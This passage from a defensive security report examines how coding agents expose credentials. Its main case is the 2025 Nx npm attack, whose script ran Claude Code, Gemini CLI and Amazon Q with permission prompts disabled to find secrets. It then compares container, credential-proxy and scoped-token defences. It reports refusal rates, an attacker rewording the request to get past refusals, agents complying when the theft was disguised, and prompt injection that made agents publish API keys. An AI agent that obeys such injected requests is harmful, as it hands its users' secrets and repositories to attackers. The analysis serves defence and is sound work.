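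2. That night someone pointed out the flaw on X, and the team removed the job from the main branch the next day. Older branches still contained it.
3. On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request, probably against one of those branches. The job had no stored secrets, but GitHub had issued it a temporary token with write access to the repository. The attacker's commands used that token to start the job that publishes Nx, with an altered script.
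4. The publishing job had the team's token for the package registry npm. The altered script sent this token to the attacker.
5. On 26 August, at 22:32 UTC, the attacker used it to publish the first poisoned versions.

Like Hardy's compiler, the title-checking job was a confused deputy. It ran a stranger's text with the project's authority. The team had considered the flaw minor because the job itself had no secrets.

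The attacker published eight poisoned versions of the main package. npm removed them after a little over four hours, but two related packages stayed up for almost twelve. Recent genuine versions had provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, but none of these did. npm doesn't require that record, so it installed them anyway.

Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. Nx Console, an extension for VS Code, downloaded the latest version of Nx whenever it started, just to check the version number, so opening the editor during those four hours was enough to install the malicious version. The advisory also lists AI agents among the less obvious ways a package can get installed.

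### What the script took without a coding agent

npm runs a package's install script automatically. On Windows this one stopped at once. On Macs and Linux it collected all environment variables, the npm configuration file, which often contains a login for the registry, and the developer's GitHub token, which it got by having GitHub CLI print it. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, also lists SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets as targets. In the code he quotes, however, their file names appear only in the request to the coding agents.

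The script then used the GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's own account and uploaded the data to it. The script encoded the data but didn't encrypt it, so anyone who found the repository could read it. If the script had no GitHub token, it uploaded nothing, but Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) point out in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* that the machine was still infected. The script also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a terminal opens.

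Two security companies examined the leaked data, and their counts differ because they collected different samples. Neither could count machines where the script ran without uploading anything.

| | Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* | GitGuardian (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the first leak | Over 1,700 users | 1,346 repositories, of which 1,079 contained secrets |
| Secrets in it | Over 2,000 verified | 2,349 distinct, about half still valid when checked |
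| Victims with a coding agent installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Private repositories later made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

### What the coding agents added

The script looked for three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started any it found with permission prompts turned off and asked for a list of files likely to contain secrets or wallets. The script then read the listed files itself and added their contents to the upload.

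Using the coding agent gave the attacker no new permissions, because the script and the agent ran as the same user. The agent could, in principle, search for sensitive files and recognize them in unexpected places. Wiz suggests that using it may also have helped the malware avoid detection, while giving the malware more ways to fail.

The attempt to use coding agents to find credentials often failed. GitGuardian counted 366 machines on which the script had targeted a coding agent, and only 95 of them (26%) had produced the requested list. Wiz reports success in under a quarter of cases, but that may be a fraction of all victims, including those without a coding agent. Wiz had data on just over a thousand victims and found leaked files from 225. If about half of the victims had a coding agent, the method worked on nearly half of the machines where it could have. The success rate is therefore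 uncertain, somewhere between a quarter and a half.

GitGuardian attributes the failures mostly to refusals. Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini a smaller share. The attacker rewrote the request during the attack, and a version that described the task as authorized penetration testing led to more refusals. Many other attempts failed for reasons such as an expired login or an account with no credit. Gemini CLI's default restriction to the project directory stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other runs, the coding agent searched only Nx's directory and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

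Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files leaked through the coding agents, compared with more than 2,000 verified secrets in the attack as a whole. The agents therefore accounted for at most about one secret in twenty, and a simple script that searched known locations collected the rest. Most of the secrets the agents found were keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency.

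The refusals are weak evidence about what a coding agent would do today, because the models are more than a year old and the requests were fairly blatant. In Anthropic's later exercise, which hid the theft among ordinary setup steps, Claude Code complied almost every time.

### From one developer's token to an employer's repositories

GitHub disabled the repositories of stolen data at about 09:00 UTC on 27 August. Wiz's first report, *s1ngularity* (2025), estimates that they had been public for around eight hours, long enough for the attacker and others to copy them. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in them were still valid on the morning of 28 August, and almost 80% on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked the tokens in bulk, which left about 5% valid by the evening of 30 August.

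Before that, in the second phase, someone used the stolen tokens to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. This began at about 16:00 UTC on 28 August and took about ten hours. It needed only a simple Python script, which connected through the anonymizing network Tor. Each request came with a valid token from a user who was allowed to make the change, so the script exploited no flaw in GitHub.

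This was lateral movement inside a code host. The attackers had started on a developer's laptop, but two thirds of the 480 or more accounts that had repositories exposed in this phase belonged to organizations. One organization had over 700 repositories exposed. According to Kurmi, the attackers also copied some organizations' repositories into the compromised users' accounts, where the copies could remain after the organizations had secured the originals.

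Private repositories often contain more credentials. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in the newly public ones. Of these, 11,168 were valid, several times the number in the first leak. On 31 August, after GitHub's mass revocation, an attacker used two more compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to one organization.

Employers had little chance of noticing the first phase, because the stolen data appeared in their employees' personal accounts, outside company logs. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations, and the vast majority hadn't known they were affected.

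In at least one case, an attacker moved from GitHub into a company's cloud. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an intruder, which Google calls UNC6426, started with one developer's GitHub token from the Nx attack. The company's AWS account was set up to give automated jobs on GitHub temporary access, which avoids storing an AWS key. UNC6426 abused this setup to create an administrator role, then copied the company's files and destroyed data in its production systems. All of this took less than 72 hours.

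Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the case as attackers using language models to automate credential theft. That probably overstates the coding agent's role in stealing the GitHub token, since the script could get one directly from GitHub CLI.

An attacker compromised Nx again in May 2026, using a GitHub token stolen from one of its contributors. The contributor's computer had installed a malicious package from another project during a routine update. According to Nx, the attacker used the token for about five days and four hours. Two days after its last recorded use, a poisoned version of Nx Console appeared on Microsoft's extension marketplace, uploaded under the contributor's identity. StepSecurity, citing the official advisory, reports that it was live for about 11 minutes. After the 2025 attack, the Nx team had stopped using npm tokens to publish its packages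 and required manual approval for each release. Those changes protected the npm packages but didn't restrict what an attacker could do with a contributor's login.

### What a container would have changed

None of the investigators compared victims by how they had set up their machines, so a comparison has to rely on what the script did. Suppose Ruth installs the poisoned package either directly on her Linux laptop, where GitHub CLI keeps its token in a plain text file, or in a container on that laptop. The last column assumes the attacker has rewritten the script to use any available login.

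| Setup | What the 2025 script would have uploaded | What a rewritten script could reach on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| No container | Her GitHub token, npm login and environment variables, plus any files a coding agent listed | All 40 repositories, until she revokes the token |
| Container with mounted login directories | Her GitHub token, the container's environment variables, and any mounted files a coding agent listed | All 40 repositories, until she revokes the token |
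| Container with only a forwarded SSH agent | Nothing | All 40 repositories, through Git, while the socket is open |
| Container with only a single-repository token | Nothing | One repository, until the token expires or she revokes it |

A container with mounted login directories would have hidden most of Ruth's files, including any wallet or unmounted SSH key. The shutdown command would have affected only the container's terminals. But the attackers did the most damage with the GitHub token, which the mount would have exposed. Anthropic's firewall script wouldn't have stopped the upload, because the data went to GitHub, which the script allows.

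A container might have helped more for many of the actual victims. GitGuardian found that 85% of the infected machines were Macs, where GitHub CLI normally keeps its token in the Keychain. Any program on the Mac can run GitHub CLI to print the token. But a configuration directory mounted in a container would hold no token unless the developer had also logged in from inside the container.

If the script had had access only to a forwarded SSH agent, it would have found no GitHub token and uploaded nothing. It didn't try to use SSH agents. A rewritten version could have used the agent's socket to copy and change all 40 repositories and to log in to Ruth's three internal servers. It couldn't have made her repositories public, because that isn't a Git operation, but the attacker could have published the copies elsewhere.

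The time limit would also have mattered because the second phase began about 41 hours after the first poisoned package appeared, and Ruth would have closed the container by then. An attacker relying on SSH agents would have had to copy the repositories on each victim's machine separately, during that victim's working session, instead of working through a list of tokens two days later. An eight-hour access token would also have expired by then.

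The script would have ignored Ruth's single-repository token for a more accidental reason. It kept only the OAuth tokens that GitHub CLI normally uses and the older personal access tokens, and GitHub can't limit either kind to one repository. Tokens that it can limit begin with different letters. Without a token it would keep, the script would have had no way to upload anything.

An attacker could remove that obstacle by changing one line. The script would then have Ruth's token, but the token would work on only one repository and couldn't access the other 39. It also couldn't create a new repository in her account, so the attacker would need another place to send the data. If the token could only read and write code, the attacker couldn't make even that one repository public, but they could still plant a backdoor in it.

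All of this assumes the package runs only inside the container. If Ruth also had Nx Console installed on the host, opening an editor window there could have run the same script with access to her GitHub token and everything else in her home directory.

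## Credential proxies: Docker Sandboxes and Claude Code on the web

The Nx script could only steal logins that it could read. A credential proxy keeps the real login outside the container, where such a script cannot read it. The coding agent can still fetch code and call its model provider, and so can an injected command. Docker and Anthropic both offer products with such a proxy, but the proxies check very different things before they add a login.

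Revoking a leaked key may come too late. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images with decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round of 100 images, bots used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute, and the fastest took 7.86 seconds. The OpenAI and Claude keys lost their entire balances, the OpenAI keys about a month after the last image went up. Bots constantly search public registries, so these times don't apply to a key in a private container, but an injected command can send that key straight to an attacker.

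### One request through a credential proxy

When a coding agent runs GitHub CLI to open a pull request, a proxy like the one described in Docker's *Manage credentials* handles the request as follows.

1. GitHub CLI finds a placeholder, such as the text `proxy-managed`, where it would normally find a token. It puts the placeholder in the request's authorization header, the field that tells GitHub who is asking.
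2. The request goes to the proxy on the host.
3. The proxy checks whether it has a credential for the destination, here `api.github.com`.
4. It gets the real token from the host and writes it over the placeholder.
5. It forwards the request to GitHub over its own encrypted connection, and passes the reply back to the container.

A proxy can also accept requests with no credential. The placeholder is useful because many programs won't run without a key, and some check the key's format.

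If an attacker copies the placeholder, GitHub won't accept it. But an attacker who can run commands in the container doesn't need the real token, because the proxy adds it to any request that passes the check in step 3. Docker's proxy mainly checks the domain. A stricter proxy could check which repository the request concerns or what it would change.

### Why HTTPS makes this harder

An ordinary proxy can't carry out step 4 for an HTTPS request. The program in the container opens a connection to GitHub through the proxy and then encrypts everything it sends. As Anthropic's deployment guide explains, the proxy can't see or change the contents, so it can't add a token.

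One solution is for the proxy to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate for `github.com`, reads and changes the request, then encrypts it again for the real GitHub. Programs normally reject such a certificate, so the developer has to install the proxy's certificate authority as a trusted one in the container. The authority's private key must stay outside the container, because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to programs inside.

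Some programs also ignore proxy settings, as the `fetch()` function built into Node.js does by default. Their requests bypass the proxy and its checks if the container has another route to the internet, and fail if it doesn't. A developer can redirect all traffic to the proxy at the network level, but the proxy still has to decrypt it.

Decrypting traffic also helps the proxy filter it. Without decryption, the proxy has to rely on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns about domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted site in the visible part of a connection and requests a different site in the encrypted part. This can work when the same provider hosts both sites.

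The other solution is a separate tool outside the container that makes the authenticated request. For example, the coding agent calls the tool to push a branch, and the tool logs in to the code host. Anthropic suggests doing this with an MCP server. This approach doesn't require intercepting encrypted traffic, and the tool can be limited to a few actions. But project scripts that run Git directly don't use the tool, so they will fail unless they are changed.

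Requests to the model are easier to handle. The `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting makes Claude Code send them to the proxy unencrypted. The proxy adds the key and encrypts each request before forwarding it.

### How Docker Sandboxes works

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, all outgoing TCP traffic, including web and SSH connections, passes through a proxy on the host. Docker's *Security model* says the proxy blocks every destination the policy doesn't allow.

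The coding agent has administrator rights inside the virtual machine, but Docker enforces its network rules on the host, so an injected command can't remove them, although it presumably could remove the rules in Trail of Bits' container.

Docker normally keeps the real credentials in the host's encrypted store. On Linux machines without one, it falls back to a file that the sandbox can't read but other programs running as the developer can. An independent test of version 0.31.1, described in DZone, found no API keys in the sandbox's environment even though the coding agent was making authenticated requests.

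For GitHub, Docker suggests taking the token from GitHub CLI on the host, which normally has the broad `repo` scope. The proxy adds this token to requests for `github.com`, `api.github.com` and four other domains. An injected command in the sandbox can therefore use the full scope, including any administrator rights the developer has.

Even so, Docker's proxy would have stopped the 2025 Nx script. In the sandbox, GitHub CLI would have given the script only a placeholder, which it would have discarded as the wrong kind of token. A rewritten script could have sent requests with the placeholder and let the proxy add the real token, but only while the sandbox was running.

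### Narrowing what Docker's proxy allows

The developer can give the proxy a different token that works for only one repository. An injected command can then use the token only there, and the attacker still can't copy it. Docker makes service credentials available to all new sandboxes by default, so a developer with several projects should also use the `--sandbox` option, which ties a credential to one sandbox.

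Docker's network rules offer a second way to narrow access. According to the release notes for version 0.53.0, the rules can match the path in a web address as well as the domain. A developer could use this to allow only one repository's address on `github.com`. This works for Git over HTTPS, which puts the repository's name in the address. But GitHub CLI sends many of its requests to a single address and names the repository inside the request, so a path rule has to allow or block all of those requests together.

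Path rules are also easy to get slightly wrong. Before version 0.53.0, released on 11 November, the rules were case-sensitive, although GitHub repository names aren't. A rule that blocked one capitalization of a private repository's name could have missed another. A limited token avoids this problem because GitHub enforces the limit.

### Logins that bypass the proxy

The proxy can't protect a credential that enters the sandbox by another route. For example, Docker forwards the host's SSH agent by default, so a developer who gives the proxy a token for one repository may still be letting the sandbox use a personal SSH key that works for all their repositories. The network policy limits which servers the sandbox can contact over SSH, but not what the key can do on those servers.

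Docker has also had to fix accidental credential leaks into its sandboxes. Version 0.37.0, released on 24 July 2026, let developers connect to a sandbox over SSH. According to Docker's release notes, these connections copied variables such as `GH_TOKEN` and `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` from the developer's computer into the sandbox. Docker turned off this copying by default five days later. On 6 August it fixed a similar leak, in which SSH sessions from Anthropic's Claude Desktop app exposed the app's OAuth access tokens inside the sandbox.

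Logging in from inside the sandbox can have the same effect. For the coding agents that Docker supports directly, the developer can sign in on the host, and the token stays there. Docker doesn't support this for third-party agents. If the developer signs in to one from inside the sandbox, the real token ends up in the sandbox.

Docker's experimental "custom secrets" are for services that expect the key somewhere other than the usual header. The proxy replaces a placeholder with the real secret anywhere in a request to a permitted host. If that host lets users save text and read it later, an injected command could presumably save the placeholder there and read back the secret. Docker recommends the ordinary method, which only overwrites the header, wherever it works.

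Finally, the project itself may contain passwords. Docker's clone mode mounts the repository as read-only and gives the coding agent a private copy to work on, so the agent can't change the host's files. It can still read the whole original directory, including `.env` files and anything else that Git ignores. It can therefore read a password that Claude Code saved in `.claude/settings.local.json`, just as it could in an ordinary container.

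### CVE-2026-136998: approved once, sent anywhere

In late 2026, security researcher Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs found that Docker's proxy could be made to send real credentials to an attacker. The flaw was in how Docker Sandboxes handled kits, packages of settings for running a particular coding agent or adding a tool. A kit lists the services that need credentials and the domains where the proxy should add them.

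A third-party kit could name its author's server as a destination for a credential, so Docker asks the developer for approval before using one. It records the answer on the host as a "binding", which might allow the Anthropic key to be used at `api.anthropic.com`. According to Docker's documentation, Docker asks again if the kit later requests a domain that the binding doesn't cover.

Versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0 didn't reliably do this. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report relaying BleepingComputer's coverage, the program checked only whether the developer had approved the service, without comparing the domain. An attack would have worked as follows.

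1. A developer installs a harmless third-party kit and approves the use of an Anthropic key at Anthropic's address.
2. The kit's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, publishes a new version that names a different server.
3. The developer starts a sandbox with the new version. Docker finds an earlier approval for Anthropic and doesn't ask again.
4. A request goes to the new server, and the proxy adds the real key.

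The attacker then has the key and can use it from anywhere. The attacker doesn't have to break out of the virtual machine, because the proxy on the host sends the key out. The proxy is another confused deputy, because it uses the developer's authority for a destination that only the kit's author chose.

A kit can change without the developer noticing. According to Docker's documentation, a kit loaded from a Git repository comes from the default branch unless the developer specifies a revision. Naming an exact commit would have blocked this attack, since a commit's contents can't change. An injected command probably couldn't have used the flaw on its own, because the kit's settings are outside the sandbox, though it might have if the kit was stored in a writable project directory.

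PCQuest lists 13 affected integrations: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. They all use the same code to handle credentials. The demonstration used a test Anthropic credential, and the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

That is only mildly reassuring, because an attack would have left little trace. Docker's log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it. A developer who used a third-party kit with an affected version can't rule out a leak by checking the log alone, so replacing the keys is safer. The flaw existed for less than 15 weeks, from the release of version 0.39.0 on 19 August to the fix on 30 November.

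Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy follow the list of approved domains, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth logins. It treats a binding that lists no domains as missing. The fix restores the documented behavior, but a kit's author can still request a new domain, and a developer who approves every request without reading it will send the key there.

### Claude Code on the web: a proxy that reads Git

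Claude Code on the web runs each session in a sandbox on remote servers instead of the developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Git in the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose. The proxy checks this credential and the contents of the request, as well as the domain. It might check, for instance, that a push goes only to the branch configured for the session. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

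Unlike Docker's placeholder, the limited credential is a working login, but only for the proxy, not for GitHub. An attacker who copied it and could reach the proxy from elsewhere would still face the same checks.

The proxy can perform these checks because a Git push begins with a readable description of the requested changes. A push over HTTPS has two main steps.

1. Git asks the server for its current list of branches. The web address contains the repository's name and the word `git-receive-pack`, which means a push. For a fetch the word is `git-upload-pack`. A proxy can therefore tell from the address which repository the request concerns and whether Git wants to read or write.
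2. Git sends the changes. The data begins with one line for each branch to be updated, giving the identifier of its current commit, the identifier of the new commit and the branch's full name, such as `refs/heads/fix-login`. The compressed commits and files come after these lines.

The proxy reads the lines before it forwards anything. If every line names the permitted branch, it adds the token. If any line names another branch or a tag, it rejects the whole push. It checks every line because a single push can update several branches. An all-zero identifier means the push creates or deletes a branch, so the proxy can also block deletions.

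A forced push, which replaces a branch's history instead of adding to it, is harder for the proxy to detect because its lines look the same as those of an ordinary push. The proxy would have to examine the commits themselves to tell the two apart, or leave the matter to the code host's branch protection rules.

A proxy that only relays an SSH agent's signatures can't check this, because the SSH agent signs the login before Git sends the repository's name. The check covers only requests made through Git. GitHub's API can also change branches, so a system that attached the same token to API requests without inspecting them would undo the restriction.

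### What an injected command can still do with one branch

Even when credentials are kept outside the sandbox, an injected command can add a backdoor to the permitted branch, and the proxy will push it because the branch is correct. Catching the backdoor then depends on the developer's review, as with any other change by the coding agent. Anthropic's claim that keeping credentials outside the sandbox protects the user from further harm, even if the code inside is compromised, is therefore too strong.

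On GitHub, a push can also start automated jobs before anyone has reviewed the code. If the project runs its tests on every branch, the attacker's code runs in those jobs, with access to whatever credentials the jobs have. If the real token allows it, the attacker could also change the files that define the jobs. The Nx attacker got the project's npm token by running an altered script in an automated job. A developer who relies on a branch restriction should therefore keep publishing and deployment credentials out of jobs that run on unreviewed branches.

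The restriction also does little for confidentiality. The coding agent has to read the project's code, and an injected command can send that code to any site the session can reach. If the repository is public, the command could also publish a private file by committing it and pushing to the permitted branch.

### The Cowork incident: an attacker's key on an approved domain

Sending data to an approved site doesn't require the user's login. In the Claude Cowork incident described earlier, Claude uploaded the user's files using the attacker's key, while Cowork's real credentials stayed in the host's credential store.

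Anthropic now suggests treating each entry in a list of permitted domains as a grant of every capability available there. It had thought of its own list as a filter on destinations, but permitting `api.anthropic.com` so that Claude could work had also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix was a second proxy, which decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and accepts only requests with the session's own token. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. An attacker with full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy, but commands in Cowork run as an ordinary user, so the attacker would first need another flaw to gain that control.

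Docker's proxy overwrites the authorization header, which should stop this theft. If a command in the sandbox sends Anthropic a request with the attacker's key, the proxy replaces that key with the developer's, so the files go to the developer's account. This works only if the developer has stored a credential for that service and the proxy overwrites every header the service accepts for authentication. If a permitted domain has no stored credential, the attacker's key would go through unchanged.

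Overwriting the header doesn't prevent a data leak if the developer's own account can publish the data. A GitHub CLI token can create public repositories, which is how the Nx script released its victims' data. An injected command could do the same through Docker's proxy without having access to the token.

Anthropic points out that the virtual machine worked as designed and that its own proxy failed. The Docker flaw follows the same pattern. Attackers have probed virtual machines and kernels for years, while each vendor's credential proxy is new and has to interpret complicated requests correctly. Anthropic's deployment guide lists established proxies that can add credentials, such as Envoy, but a developer would still have to write the rules for a particular repository or branch.

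### Hiding a secret and limiting its use

A proxy can hide a credential, so that nothing in the container can read it, and can limit the credential by refusing some of the requests it would allow. Either protection can exist without the other. Docker's proxy hides a GitHub CLI token but lets the container do almost anything on GitHub with it. A one-repository token in an environment variable is limited but not hidden, so an injected command can copy it but can't use it on any other repository.

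Hiding a credential mainly restricts how long an attacker can use it, and from where. It also simplifies cleanup, because the developer doesn't have to replace a token that never left the host. Limiting what the credential can do reduces the damage during the attack and still helps if the hiding fails. In the Docker flaw, a GitHub token that worked for one repository would have given the attacker access to only that repository.

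The Stony Brook experiment offers some evidence for limiting a credential's permissions. In its second round, the researchers restricted the permissions of some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and Help Net Security reports that bots didn't use any of the restricted keys to run a model. Those bots wanted model usage to consume or resell, so the restricted keys were useless to them. A token limited to one project would still be enough for an attacker who wants to plant code in that project.

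Hiding a credential always depends on a list of servers the proxy may send it to, because a proxy that sends the credential to the wrong server has revealed it.

### What Ruth's proxies expose

Ruth moves her coding agent to Docker Sandboxes, lets the proxy use her GitHub CLI token, and turns off SSH agent forwarding. When the agent follows the malicious issue, the injected command can read only a placeholder for the token, but the proxy adds the real token to the command's requests, so the command can change all 40 repositories. She stops the sandbox an hour later. The attacker has no token to use after that, but any collaborator or webhook the command added is still there.

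If she had left SSH agent forwarding on, the command could also have used her personal key. It couldn't have reached the three internal servers unless she had allowed them in the network policy, which is better than a container that shares her laptop's VPN connection.

She could instead use Claude Code on the web for the project. The injected command could then push only to the session's branch, and it couldn't reach the other 39 repositories through the Git proxy. It shouldn't be able to reach the internal servers either, since the session runs on remote servers outside her company's network.

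| Ruth's setup, without an SSH agent | GitHub login that the attacker can copy | What the injected command can change on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Container with her GitHub CLI token in a mounted file | Her full token | 40 repositories, until she revokes the token |
| Docker Sandboxes with her GitHub CLI token | None | 40 repositories, while the sandbox runs |
| Container with a one-repository token in a variable | The one-repository token | One repository, until the token expires or she revokes it |
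| Docker Sandboxes with a one-repository token | None | One repository, while the sandbox runs |
| Claude Code on the web | A credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy | One branch, while the session lasts |
| Docker Sandboxes in clone mode, with no GitHub login | None | Nothing, until she pushes the changes herself |

The last arrangement needs no GitHub credential because the repository is already on Ruth's laptop. The coding agent commits to its private copy, and Ruth fetches the commits from the sandbox, reads them and pushes them with her own login. This arrangement suits tasks that only involve editing code. If the agent also has to read issues in a private repository or open pull requests, Ruth has to give the proxy a token again, and a token limited to one repository is enough for both.

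## Repository-scoped and short-lived credentials

Some GitHub credentials are limited to one repository, some expire within hours, and a few have both limits. The credentials developers know best have neither limit by default.

### What GitHub offers

GitHub has two types of personal access token, classic and fine-grained. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a classic token works for all the user's own repositories and those in organizations the user can access. For a fine-grained token, the user chooses one owner (a person or an organization), some of that owner's repositories, and separate permissions for code, issues, pull requests and so on.

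A deploy key is an SSH key that an administrator attaches to a repository instead of to a person. An installation access token belongs to a GitHub App, which has its own identity and works only on the repositories where someone has installed it. GitHub also creates an installation access token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for each job in a workflow, which is a set of automated jobs. Some developers run coding agents in these jobs.

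| Credential | Repositories | Actions | Lifetime | Who appears to be acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token | All that the user can access | Whatever its broad scopes allow | No limit unless the user sets one | The user |
| Fine-grained token | Chosen repositories of one owner, plus read access to public ones | Chosen permissions | Up to a year, or no limit | The user |
| Deploy key | One | Git only, either read-only or read and write | No limit | No particular user, since the key belongs to the repository |
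| Installation access token | Chosen repositories where the app is installed | Chosen permissions, within the app's own | One hour | The app |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | The workflow's own repository | The permissions set for the job | Until the job ends, at most six hours on GitHub's machines | GitHub's automation app |

A fine-grained token can still be long-lived. GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024) announced fine-grained tokens with no expiry date, because developers said they needed them before they could give up classic tokens. Organizations limit fine-grained tokens to 366 days by default, which is still a long time for an attacker to hold a stolen token.

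A deploy key gives access to only one repository, but that access can be powerful. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* warns that a key with write access can do what an organization member with admin access can do. SSH restricts the key to Git operations, but a branch rule that exempts administrators may not block its pushes. The key also keeps working after the person who created it leaves the project. GitHub recommends using a GitHub App instead.

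The last column of the table is mainly useful after an attack. If the coding agent uses Ruth's fine-grained token, its pull requests and comments appear under her name, mixed in with her own. With an installation token, they appear under the app's name, so she can list them and check each one.

### Forty repositories or one, with and without an expiry

Suppose an injected command copies Ruth's token ten minutes after she starts a session, and she finds out three days later.

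| Ruth's token | What the attacker can do in the next 50 minutes | What the attacker can do three days later |
|---|---|---|
| 40 repositories, no expiry | Read and change all 40 | The same, until she revokes the token |
| 40 repositories, one hour | Read and change all 40 | Nothing with the token, but still read the copies made earlier |
| One repository, no expiry | Read and change one | The same, until she revokes the token |
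| One repository, one hour | Read and change one | Nothing with the token, but still read the copy made earlier |

A script can copy 40 ordinary repositories in a few minutes, so a one-hour limit on the token wouldn't keep them private, though it would stop the attacker from coming back for code that Ruth's colleagues write next week. Limiting the token to one repository protects the other 39 from the start, so it is the better choice if Ruth can have only one of the two limits.

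In the 2025 Nx attack, a one-hour limit on token lifetime would have made the victims' tokens expire before the attackers used them to expose private repositories, but the job token used at the start of the attack was already temporary.

### Getting a one-hour token into a container

The installation access token is the only token in the table that a developer can use outside a workflow and that always expires within an hour. GitHub documents how a program gets one. For a coding agent, that program should run on the host.

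1. An administrator creates a GitHub App with permission to change code and open pull requests, installs it on the repositories where coding agents will work, and downloads the app's private key.
2. When Ruth starts a session, the program signs a short statement with this key to prove that it represents the app.
3. It sends the statement to GitHub along with the name of the project's repository and the permissions the task needs.
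4. GitHub returns a token and its expiry time, and the program passes only the token into the container.

If the program requests a token without naming a repository, the token works for every repository where the app is installed. If the program doesn't specify permissions, the token gets all of the app's permissions. The app's private key has to stay out of the container because anyone who holds it can request new tokens, including ones for the other repositories.

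### Five minutes from search to data

An automated attacker can find and use a credential in much less than an hour. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers had used ARTEX, an open-source program for automated security testing, to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. The attackers had been using it this way since August, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). In one case, five minutes after the search began, an AI agent had found a working secret, logged in as the application, and started taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for passwords and keys.

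Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the figure comes from a single case and isn't an average. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* attributes the case to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it only to AI agents in general. Neither point changes the comparison with a one-hour token, which has 30 minutes left on average if it is stolen at a random moment, six times as long as this attack took.

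Expiry is much better protection against old leaks. The secret in Microsoft's case was in a public repository, and a one-hour lifetime would have made it worthless if it had been there for more than an hour before the search. Help Net Security cites GitGuardian's finding that more than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but even half that share would leave attackers many working secrets to find.

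An injected command finds a token that is in use, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on old leaks. The token's permissions then determine what the attacker can do in the first five minutes. In Microsoft's case, the application's login could read a store of other secrets, which the attacker could keep using after that login expired.

### What automatic renewal does to a time limit

Many tasks take longer than the hour an installation token lasts, so developers automate renewal. GitHub's SDKs request a new token whenever the old one expires. If the SDK runs inside the container, the GitHub App's private key has to be there too, and an attacker who copies the key can request tokens until the app's owner replaces it.

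Renewing tokens on the host is safer but still extends the attacker's access. Suppose the host gives Ruth's container a new one-hour token every hour during an eight-hour day. An injected command that keeps running can read each token as it arrives, so the attacker has access for the rest of the day and up to an hour afterward. If the container runs day and night, as Huang's Raspberry Pi did, the time limit mostly helps after the developer notices the attack and stops the container.

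GitHub Apps' eight-hour user tokens have the same weakness as GitHub CLI's expiring logins if the refresh token is in the container. The app's owner can also turn off expiry, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*.

A developer can keep some of the benefit of short-lived tokens by renewing them only while a particular task is running and limiting how long that task can run. A two-hour task then gets two tokens, and an attacker who is still in the container after the task ends receives no new ones.

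### A job token and an API key in the same comment

In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University published a set of attacks they called "Comment and Control". Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the attacks worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that ran in GitHub workflows. The researchers put instructions in the text of pull requests and issues, and the agents published the job's credentials on GitHub. In some cases, opening a pull request started the job without anyone prompting the agent.

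In the attack on Anthropic's code review tool, one comment contained both the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` and an Anthropic API key. The GitHub token worked for one repository and expired when the job ended, but anyone who copied the API key could use it until its owner replaced it. Google's tool published a Gemini API key in a similar way.

GitHub's token had about the narrowest limits in the table above, but those limits didn't protect the key stored in the same environment. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* describes a related flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. The software removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but its separate file-reading tool could still read them. A developer who has limited the GitHub token therefore still has to check every other secret that the coding agent's process can read.

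A short-lived token can also be harder to revoke. GitHub provides no way to revoke a `GITHUB_TOKEN` by hand, so during an attack the repository's owner can only wait for the job to end and disable workflows to prevent new tokens. A GitHub App can revoke its own installation tokens before they expire.

### What a push can start

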